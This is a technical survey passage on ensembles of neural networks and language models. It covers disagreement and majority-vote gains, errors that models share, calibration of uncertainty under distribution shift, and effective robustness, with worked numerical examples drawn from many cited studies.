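With more features than examples, many solutions fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest weights has a noise variance of

σ² · n/(p − n − 1), for p > n + 1.

For 100 examples and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from label noise | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With about 100 features, the model has just enough flexibility to fit the data, and small changes in the labels change its weights drastically, so models trained on different samples disagree most at this size. With 1,000 features, the model can fit the same label noise through many small adjustments that hardly affect its other predictions.

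Abe and colleagues saw a similar switch when they made ResNets wider or deeper. Disagreement first rose with size and then fell, while the ensembles improved throughout. They could not tell whether the switch came exactly at the interpolation threshold, because regularisation during training obscured it.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *When are ensembles really effective?* that decision trees never get past the threshold. A tree stops splitting once it classifies all its training examples correctly, so raising the limit on its number of leaves has no further effect. Its disagreement with other trees therefore stays at the peak, which makes trees unusually good ensemble members.

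### Disagreement relative to error

Theisen and colleagues also asked how much a majority vote improves on its average member. They measure the gain as a share of the members' errors:

improvement rate = (mean member error − error of the vote) / mean member error.

They relate this to the *disagreement–error ratio*, which is the probability that two randomly drawn members give different answers, divided by the mean member error. For K classes, they prove that

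ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] · ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

With two classes, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. If the members are wrong 10% of the time and disagree 15% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the vote must remove at least half of the errors. If they disagree only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and the vote can remove at most half. Members that disagree 15% of the time but are wrong 30% of the time also have a ratio of 0.5, so the disagreement rate means little without the error rate.

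The lower limit depends on a condition that Theisen and colleagues call *competence*. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an item. For every t between 0 and ½, W must fall between t and ½ at least as often as it falls between ½ and 1 − t. Roughly, narrow majorities for the right answer must be at least as common as narrow majorities against it. The earlier example, in which three classifiers with 60% accuracy produced a vote with 40% accuracy, violates this condition because the majority was wrong in every split vote.

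Competence held in the ensembles that Theisen and colleagues checked, but checking it requires labels. It requires most members to be right on at least half of the items, so it can't hold for ordinary networks in the Colored MNIST domain where the link between colour and label is reversed, because they are right on about 10% of the items there.

The improvement rate and the ratio correlated at 0.96 or higher in six of eight experimental settings. The ratio also fell sharply once networks could fit their training data perfectly. Every ensemble of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a ratio below 1 consisted of such networks. Ensembles of 25 BERT language models, fine-tuned on seven small text-classification tasks, had ratios below 1 on all seven and gained little from voting.

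These results agree with those of Abe and colleagues but concern a different question. The improvement rate is the fraction by which voting reduces the members' average error, so an ensemble with a high rate can still have a higher error than another ensemble. If members with 10% error have an improvement rate of 0.4, the vote has 6% error. If members with 5% error have a rate of only 0.1, the vote has 4.5% error.

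### Networks trained in very different ways

The networks in these experiments mostly learned in similar ways. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) looked at what happens when networks learn in different ways. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with each of 82 image models. Some of these differed from it only in their random initialisation, and others in hyperparameters, architecture, training objective or training data. Most comparisons used only models with between 74% and 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in the models' individual accuracy could not explain why some pairs did better than others.

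The researchers measured disagreement as the share of pictures that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. This share grew as the training methods diverged, and was largest for models that differed in both training data and objective. The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5%. Its most different partner was ALIGN, which was trained on captioned web pictures and used without further training. ALIGN scored 75.5% alone, and the two models together reached 83.4%.

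For two models, the gain has a simple form. Let u be the share of pictures that only one model gets right, and c the fraction of those on which the ensemble follows the right one. If the ensemble is wrong wherever both models are wrong, then

ensemble accuracy = mean member accuracy + (c − ½) · u.

Disagreement therefore helps only if the ensemble's prediction matches the correct model's more than half the time. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that both u and c rose as the models' training methods became more different. When models were trained differently, each tended to be more confident on the pictures that only it got right, which gave it more influence on the combined prediction. CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. To get the best results, the researchers also had to correct each model's confidence by temperature scaling.

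Even much weaker models could help. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2% gave 77.7%. The researchers also searched for the best weaker partner for each of four stronger models (accuracies in %):

| Stronger model | Weaker partner | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, 85.1 | SEResNeXt-26d, 77.6 | 85.7 |
| ALIGN, 84.7 | Inception-V3, 77.9 | 85.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3, 80.9 | ALIGN without further training, 75.5 | 84.9 |
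| BiT-1k, 82.9 | ALIGN without further training, 75.5 | 83.2 |

In every pair, one model was trained on captions and the other on labelled images. Combining BiT-1k with several weaker models in an ensemble raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The two studies agree that variety helps when models are of equal quality, but they differ on how much. Abe and colleagues cite the other study as evidence that mixing architectures and training procedures brings only marginal gains, which doesn't fit the pair that reached 83.4%. They acknowledge elsewhere that additional training data can be an exception. Part of the pair's improvement may come from such data, since ALIGN was trained on far more images than the ResNet-50.

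The results with weaker members show that the most accurate networks don't always make the best ensemble. This doesn't contradict the pool experiment, which didn't include such combinations. Using weaker members can still mean passing up a more accurate model, since the best of these ensembles reached 86.7%, while two single models in the same paper scored above 90%. All these accuracies are for ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they don't show whether the models' errors would differ as much on a new domain.

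### Majority votes among language models

People who combine language models nearly always choose among existing ones, and the models vary widely in accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested whether disagreement is a good guide to choosing them. The study used three benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, with broad multiple-choice questions: 30 models and 453 questions.
- TruthfulQA, about common misconceptions: 22 models and 400 questions.
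- MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs: 20 models and 578 questions.

Kim formed every possible group of three models and subtracted the accuracy of the best member from that of the majority vote. On MuSiQue, where answers are free text, the vote counts as right if at least two members are right. Disagreement is the share of questions that exactly one of two models gets right, averaged over the three pairs. The last two columns give its Spearman correlation with the gain, before and after controlling for the accuracy of the best member and the mean accuracy:

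| Benchmark | Groups of three | Vote beats best member (%) | Raw correlation | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,060 | 9.95 | −0.690 | +0.290 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,540 | 4.68 | −0.621 | +0.246 |
| MuSiQue | 1,140 | 0.61 | −0.585 | −0.130 |

Taken alone, the raw correlations suggest that disagreement harms a vote. But accuracy is a *confounder*: it affects both disagreement and gain. Weak models make more mistakes and so have more opportunities to disagree with others. They can also outvote a strong model. Four invented groups show how this reverses the sign:

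| Members' accuracies (%) | Disagreement | Vote accuracy (%) | Gain over best member (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90 | 0.07 | 90 | 0 |
| 90, 90, 90 | 0.11 | 93 | +3 |
| 90, 60, 60 | 0.25 | 64 | −26 |
| 90, 60, 60 | 0.39 | 76 | −14 |

Among groups whose members have the same accuracies, those that disagree more have more accurate votes. Across all four groups, however, the rank correlation between disagreement and gain is −0.6, because the groups that disagree most contain two weak models.

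The positive correlation after controlling for accuracy is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let A be the mean accuracy of three members, B the accuracy of the best, d their disagreement and F the share of questions that all three get wrong. Combining two identities that Kim gives,

gain = 3A − 2 − B + 1.5d + 2F.

If A and B stay the same, more disagreement must increase the gain unless F falls enough to offset it. The size of the controlled correlation is therefore more informative than its sign, and that size is modest. When Kim repeated the analysis on random subsets of the models, only the MMLU-Pro result was clearly different from zero. The range for TruthfulQA just touched zero, and the range for MuSiQue included it.

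Kim also tested whether disagreement on half of the questions helps to predict the gain on the other half. Disagreement explained between 1 and 6 percentage points more of the variation in the gain than the best and mean accuracies did alone. It explained no additional variation when the prediction already used the accuracies of all three members.

Nobody can be certain which model will be best on new questions. Kim chose the best member of each group on half of the questions, then compared it with the group's vote on the other half. The vote did better in only 16% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 13% on TruthfulQA and 3% on MuSiQue.

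### Errors that language models share

These results are poor partly because different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

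Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, because two accurate models that both give the right answer would both be marked wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

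That last figure limits any method that picks one of the members' answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine it. Suppose three models are each right on half of the questions, and their errors have zero correlation in every pair. Both of these cases fit that description:

| Questions on which 3 / 2 / 1 / 0 models are right (%) | At least one right (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
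|---|---|---|
| 25 / 0 / 75 / 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 0 / 75 / 0 / 25 | 75 | 75 |

The first group has the higher limit, but voting works far worse for it because usually only one model gives the right answer. A *router*, which is designed to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, could in principle do much better with that group.

In practice, it is difficult to build a router that chooses the right model for each question. On a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks, the best of Chen's 15 models scored 92.3%, while at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7% of the questions. The best of four routers closed about 9% of that gap, which could have been due to chance. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, about two and a half times the share that a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted, though this estimate rests on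 only 17 problems.

### Selecting models for a team

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of selecting from 23 language models, including by size, accuracy, model family and diversity. They tested the selections on three sets of hard science questions, with five answers from each model. The comparison was demanding because a vote among one model's own five answers already improves on a single answer. On the largest set, such a vote raised the best model's accuracy from 29.4% to 32.2%.

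Larger mixed groups nearly always did worse than smaller ones, and most fell below their best member. Selecting for diversity was especially bad for voting. The models ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so selecting for diversity alone could easily bring in weak ones. Groups from a single model family did best, though for most families this meant a smaller loss and only occasionally a gain. Routers, however, benefited most from members that answered different questions correctly, as expected, since a router needs only one member to be right.

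A model's description was also a poor guide to what it could add to an ensemble. A general-purpose Llama model matched or outperformed versions fine-tuned for physics and chemistry, even in those subjects.

Variety is more likely to help when the candidates are about equally good. Chen found that a varied ensemble beat one that combined repeated answers from a single model when the two were matched for quality. In the forecasting study by Aitchison and colleagues, the five models also had similar individual scores. They measured variety by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between forecasts. The best combination of five forecasts used two from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, and mixing them improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points. Adding the fine-tuned model to the mixture improved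 the score by about 2.7 points.

This is compatible with the results on voting, because Aitchison and colleagues averaged probabilities. A model could improve the ensemble's score by moving a forecast slightly in the right direction, even if that would not have changed the result of a vote. But they gave no confidence intervals.

Other forecasting results suggest that such variety may be hard to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging them reduces that variance by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77 and by 53% at 0.2. Some correlation is unavoidable, however, even among forecasters who reason well, because they are all predicting the same outcome. If two of them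 give an event a 50% chance, they will miss by the same amount in the same direction whether or not it happens.

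## Uncertainty measured on the training domains, and what happens under shift

A classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, helps people decide when to rely on it. A clinic might accept a diagnosis made at 99% confidence and ask a doctor to review one made at 70%. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 99% of predictions made at 99% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Deep ensembles are often better calibrated than single networks on familiar data, but that doesn't guarantee they will be well calibrated on a new domain.

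In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and tested them on ordinary images from the same datasets, deliberately leaving out shifted data. Much of the paper is about how to compare uncertainty estimates fairly.

### Mistakes in comparing uncertainty

Researchers often compare models by log-likelihood, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The result depends on each model's temperature, the number that divides its logits. A higher temperature makes a model less confident. Suppose two models choose between two classes and each has the same confidence on every picture:

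| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Best temperature | Cross-entropy at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| B | 90 | 0.999 | 0.692 | 3.1 | 0.325 |

Without temperature correction, A has the lower loss, because B's few mistakes are so confident. With the best temperatures, B's loss is clearly lower. Ashukha and colleagues saw a similar reversal on ImageNet. Giving each member of a large deep ensemble a different random crop of the picture lowered the log-likelihood before temperature correction but raised it afterwards.

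They therefore compare models by *calibrated log-likelihood*, the log-likelihood at each model's best temperature. To avoid fitting and scoring on the same images, they split the test set into random halves, fit the temperature on each half and score the model on the other, and average the results over five splits. The measure still reflects accuracy as well as uncertainty, and its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 in their experiments.

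Researchers also test whether confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUCs of two models are not comparable, as four pictures are enough to show:

| Picture | Confidence of both models | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
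| 1 | 0.9 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.8 | right | right |
| 3 | 0.6 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 0.5 | wrong | right |

Model B has the same confidences as model A and one more right answer, yet its AUC is 0.67 and A's is 1. This can happen because the AUC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its mistakes, and the two models make different mistakes. The problem doesn't arise when the task is to spot pictures from another dataset, because the correct division of the pictures is the same for every model.

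Plots of accuracy above a confidence threshold are also hard to compare between models, because a model with a higher temperature has fewer pictures above the threshold. Ashukha and colleagues recommend rejecting the same number of pictures for each model instead.

The most popular measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, and compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

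ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

The choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.62, of which 72% are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.68, of which 58% are right. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.65 gives an ECE of 0.10.

The ECE is also biased, by an amount that differs between models. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. On 100 pictures, a perfectly calibrated model that always has confidence 0.8 would have an average ECE of about 0.03. If the model instead spread its confidences evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1, the average would be about 0.10. Ashukha and colleagues also found that a more elaborate version of the measure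 ranked ensemble methods differently depending on the number of bins and another setting.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If two classes are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses the Brier score and cross-entropy as its main measures and the ECE as a secondary one.

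### How many independent networks an ensemble is worth

There are many ways to obtain an ensemble without training every member from scratch. To compare them, Ashukha and colleagues define the *deep ensemble equivalent* (DEE), the size of deep ensemble that matches a given method. If CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, the score for method m with k networks is

DEE_m(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL_deep ensemble(l) ≥ CLL_m(k).

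DEE values need not be whole numbers, because the measure is interpolated between ensemble sizes. The comparison used 1,024 independently trained networks on the CIFAR datasets and 50 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, 50 networks from snapshot ensembles had a calibrated cross-entropy of 0.830. Five independent networks did slightly better, at 0.823, so the DEE of the 50 snapshot networks was below five, at 4.2.

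The table gives results for the largest ensembles tested. The CIFAR column shows the range over both datasets and up to four architectures.

| Method | Where its networks come from | DEE of 100 networks, CIFAR | DEE of 50 networks, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | One long run with a learning rate that rises and falls, saving one network per cycle | 6.2–100 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | Similar cycles, with random noise in some training steps | 4.1–28.2 | – |
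| Fast geometric ensembling | Short cycles after ordinary training | 2.9–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWA-Gaussian | Random draws around the average weights of a run | 2.0–6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | Random draws from a learned distribution over weights | 1.3–2.6 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | Random draws around the final weights of a run | 1.1–1.6 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | 1.1–1.5 | – |

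Most of these methods average the predictions of dozens of networks to match a few independent ones. An exception is the snapshot ensemble, which scored 100 with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect that their deep ensemble was undertrained in that case.

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced SWA-Gaussian, the method closest to weight averaging, as an extension of stochastic weight averaging. It estimates the mean and spread of the weights in a run, then draws new networks from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. A hundred of these draws matched two to six independent networks, which is further evidence for building an ensemble of averages from separate runs.

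The DEE compares methods by their computation at prediction time, so it is a poor guide for anyone whose main limit is training. On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save several networks from one run matched the performance of deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs, but they could need up to 25 times as much computation per prediction.

### Test-time augmentation

A single network can also produce many predictions if one changes the picture instead of the weights. *Test-time augmentation* averages a network's predictions for random crops and mirror images of the same picture. In an ensemble, each member can receive its own random version, which adds no extra network evaluations. The table gives calibrated cross-entropy for ResNet-50s on ImageNet, where lower is better:

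| Predictor | 5 predictions averaged | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, central crop | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| One network, random crops | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Deep ensemble, central crop | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| Deep ensemble, one random crop per member | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |

One network with 50 random crops matched an ensemble of ten networks. It used five times as much compute for prediction but a tenth as much for training. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation, also with 50 random crops, did no better than the ordinary network.

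Ashukha and colleagues describe the improvement to ensembles as free, but it depends on the number of networks. An ensemble of five got worse with random crops, even at its best temperature. On the small CIFAR images, deep ensembles improved little and sometimes got worse. With ten VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, for example, the calibrated cross-entropy rose from 0.148 to 0.152.

### Calibration as corruption increases

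In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested uncertainty under shift. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. They also tested models on handwritten digits, news articles and clicks on online adverts. For the adverts, they created a shift by replacing the values of some categorical features with random new ones.

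They compared single networks, single networks with temperature scaling, deep ensembles of ten and several approximate Bayesian methods. They fitted the temperature on uncorrupted validation data, as a practitioner would have to. The table gives the ECE at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of all the corrupted test sets:

| Data | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of 10 |
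|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Adverts | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption but lost much of its benefit as corruption increased. To see why, suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.988 on every picture and is right on 90% of in-domain pictures. A temperature of 2 corrects its confidence to 0.90. On a new domain, the network has the same raw confidence but is right only 60% of the time, so the correct temperature would be about 10.8. With the old temperature, the confidence stays at 0.90 and the ECE is 0.30. The ECE would be 0.39 without correction, so the old temperature still helps a little.

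Ensembles were better calibrated than temperature-scaled networks on most of the corrupted images, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling a network's filters did not give the same improvement under moderate or severe corruption. But on the adverts, an ensemble's ECE was no lower than a single network's, although its median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385), and temperature scaling made both measures worse. On shifted digits, a Bayesian method did best, but the researchers had trouble getting it to work on larger tasks.

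### BatchEnsemble

Later researchers have used the same kind of test on cheaper ensembles. One of these, *BatchEnsemble*, has members that share most of their weights. If W is the shared weight matrix of a layer, member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ),

where r_i and s_i are two vectors that the member learns for itself and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each member therefore only rescales the rows and columns of W. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shared matrix has 262,144 weights and each member adds just 1,024.

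In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble, each with four members, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The dropout method averaged four passes through one network, with different parts switched off each time. Each cell below gives the result on ordinary test pictures, then on pictures with the highest level of corruption. Disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members.

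| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 → 55.8 | 0.034 → 0.323 | – |
| Dropout | 93.6 → 57.8 | 0.021 → 0.251 | 0.022 → 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 → 54.7 | 0.032 → 0.308 | 0.002 → 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 → 57.5 | 0.007 → 0.206 | 0.037 → 0.176 |

On ordinary pictures, the deep ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE about a fifth of the single network's. On corrupted pictures, its ECE is nearly 30 times as high, though still about a third lower than the single network's. Its members disagree almost five times as much, but not enough to stop the ensemble from being overconfident. Dropout is as accurate as the deep ensemble on corrupted pictures, but less well calibrated.

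BatchEnsemble behaves much like a single network on both kinds of picture, and its members barely differ. In a separate test on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical answers and weights, while those of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both. BatchEnsemble had 11.2 million parameters against the deep ensemble's 44.7 million, but it saved little training time (61 minutes against 75) because every member was trained on all the data.

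The result may not apply to larger networks. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, but it used wider and deeper networks and trained them for at least 250 epochs, while Zamyatin and colleagues trained theirs for 75. They attribute much of the difference in results to scale.

### Natural shifts

Replacing photographs with sketches is a larger change than blurring them. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 0.55 for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches of the same classes. The paper's correction often brought the ECE below 0.15, so much of the error was in the confidence and not only in the chosen class.

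Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. Some tasks used medical images from different scanners or hospitals, and one used DomainNet, with photographs as the training domain. The researchers also built ensembles of three randomly chosen models trained for the same task. Under shift, ensembles were better calibrated than their average member with every correction method tested. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were much better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of such models were the best calibrated overall.

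Giving each ensemble member its own temperature correction before averaging produced better calibration under shift than correcting the average. On in-domain data, however, correcting the average was better on five of the eight tasks. Choosing between the two procedures by in-domain calibration would therefore often lead to the wrong choice for a new domain.

The likely explanation is that averaging calibrated members can make an ensemble underconfident, which Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe, drawing on earlier work. Suppose two members rely on different, independent clues, and each is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8. When they agree, their average confidence is still 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time. Recalibrating the ensemble afterwards would raise its confidence in these cases to 0.94. Under shift, where networks tend to be overconfident, 0.8 may be closer to the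 ensemble's actual accuracy.

Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added unrelated photographs of textures, such as fabrics, to the data used to fit the temperature, at a ratio of about one to ten. This improved single networks' calibration under shift on all the tasks, even medical ones, but often worsened it in-domain. The method is allowed in domain generalisation because it needs no images from the new domain. For ensembles, however, it often worsened calibration both in-domain and under shift, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence and the method lowered it further.

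### Why in-domain validation misses the problem

One reason is underspecification, which means that models with the same validation score can behave differently on other data. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, the calibration of two eye-disease networks differed only on images from a new type of camera.

A model can also be badly calibrated in a region that the validation data hardly cover. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives a simple example where an input x between −1 and 1 has the label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), but the model predicts 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). At x = 0, both probabilities are 0.5. At x = 1, the true probability is 0.73 and the model predicts 0.99. The model looks well calibrated if nearly all the validation inputs lie close to 0, but its calibration error is about 0.26 on a new domain whose inputs lie close to 1, even though neither the model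 nor the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

The paper argues for calibration measures that do not change when only the mix of inputs changes. Such measures help compare models, but anyone using a model in the new domain still needs to know how large its error is there.

One can sometimes estimate that error by giving more weight to the validation examples that resemble the new domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this requires the labels for a given input to follow the same probabilities in both domains, and the new inputs to lie within the range of the old ones. Sketches do not meet the second condition if the training pictures are photographs and paintings, because the validation set then has no sketches to give more weight to. Calculating the weights also requires examples from the new domain, which are not available in domain generalisation.

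A high validation score doesn't show how much accuracy will fall on new domains. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals was right on 96.6% of validation images from those hospitals, but on only 78.7% and 67.3% of images from two other hospitals.

Validation is just as unreliable for choosing the best-calibrated model. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on four satellite and aerial datasets. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They ranked the networks by ECE on clean images and on images with simulated cloud, and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that, like Spearman's, ranges from −1 to 1. At the middle of five cloud levels, τ was 0.07, so the better calibrated of two networks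 on clean images was only slightly more likely than not to be better calibrated under cloud. For accuracy, τ was 0.39. With only 16 networks, these values are imprecise, but the agreement between rankings also declined as noise and motion blur became more severe.

Temperature scaling did not help under the same amount of cloud. Among networks pre-trained on satellite and aerial images, the mean ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat, but not always. For one network, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the middle cloud level and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. This is a weak test of deep ensembles, since all five classifiers shared the same features instead of learning their own. A probabilistic classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, so anyone choosing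 a method by its ECE on clean validation data would have rejected it.

Letting the network skip images when its confidence was low did not solve the problem either. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose when a network skipped the 10% of images on which it was least confident. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption increased, because many of the wrong answers were confident. At the highest cloud level, mean accuracy was 15%.

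### What to report for a new domain

Calibrated log-likelihood is a fair way to compare models on familiar data, but it can hide miscalibration under shift. Fitting the temperature on half of the test set uses labels from the new domain, which is a form of oracle selection. In the earlier example, the network that is right 60% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.673 at its best temperature. A practitioner who can only fit the temperature on the training domains would get 0.984. Both numbers are useful because their difference is the increase in cross-entropy from not knowing the right temperature.

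A sound evaluation of uncertainty in domain generalisation would therefore include:

- The cross-entropy and Brier score for each hidden domain and for in-domain data. The ECE can follow, with the number of bins and whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.
- Results with a temperature fitted on the training domains and, separately, with one fitted on labelled data from the hidden domain.
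- The same temperature correction for every method. For ensembles, results with the correction before and after averaging.
- Accuracy after each model has rejected the same share of its least confident predictions.
- Several hidden domains and repeated training runs.

Classifiers trained on several domains still need such tests. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) trained classifiers on three of OfficeHome's four domains and tested them on the fourth. These classifiers had slightly lower ECEs on real photographs and product pictures than classifiers trained on one domain. On art and clipart, which differ more from the other data, classifiers trained on one domain and then corrected by the paper's own methods were better calibrated.

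Studies of averaged models seldom report calibration on hidden domains. The main comparison by Arpit and colleagues gives only accuracy. Weight averaging could plausibly improve calibration, and *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) proposes it for that purpose, so that a network can label its own training data more reliably. But an improvement in that setting may not carry over to a new domain.

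An ensemble of averages could also be more overconfident than an ordinary deep ensemble, because it averages logits instead of probabilities. With two classes, if two members predict the same class, averaging their logits gives a confidence at least as high as averaging their probabilities. If the members are overconfident on a new domain, averaging logits would therefore correct this less.

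## Whether ensembles are more robust than one stronger model

An ensemble usually does better on a new domain than its members do on average. A larger or better-trained network usually does too, because networks that do well on familiar data tend to do well on unfamiliar data. Testing whether disagreement among members gives any special protection against shift therefore requires comparing the ensemble with a single network that does equally well in-domain.

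### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to make this comparison. Suppose model A falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures to 75% on shifted ones, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is still the more accurate of the two on shifted pictures, but only by one point, which is less than one would expect from its ten-point lead in-domain. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model whose in-domain accuracy is x. *Effective robustness* is what a model achieves beyond that:

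ρ = shifted accuracy − β(in-domain accuracy).

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against in-domain accuracy for 78 ordinary ImageNet models. They stretched both axes so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, then fitted a straight line. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way as the first.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several versions of CIFAR-10. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line.

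A worked example shows how to read such a line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for ImageNetV2. These apply after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve:

| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Φ⁻¹ of that accuracy | × 0.946 − 0.309 | Expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) |
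|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.706 | 0.359 | 64.0 |
| 78 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 66.3 |
| 80 | 0.842 | 0.487 | 68.7 |

A larger accuracy gain under distribution shift than in-domain is not enough to show that a method is robust. Suppose that several networks, each with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 64.0% on ImageNetV2, form an ensemble that scores 78% and 66.3%. The ensemble gains 2.0 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness is zero because a single network with 78% on ImageNet would also be expected to score 66.3% on ImageNetV2.

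High effective robustness isn't always useful either. Networks trained to resist malicious changes to their inputs were on average 6.7 points above the line on one set of video frames. But among ResNet-50s, this training lowered average accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points. Of the methods Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, though not always. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above the line, but one trained on 300 million other pictures was slightly below it.

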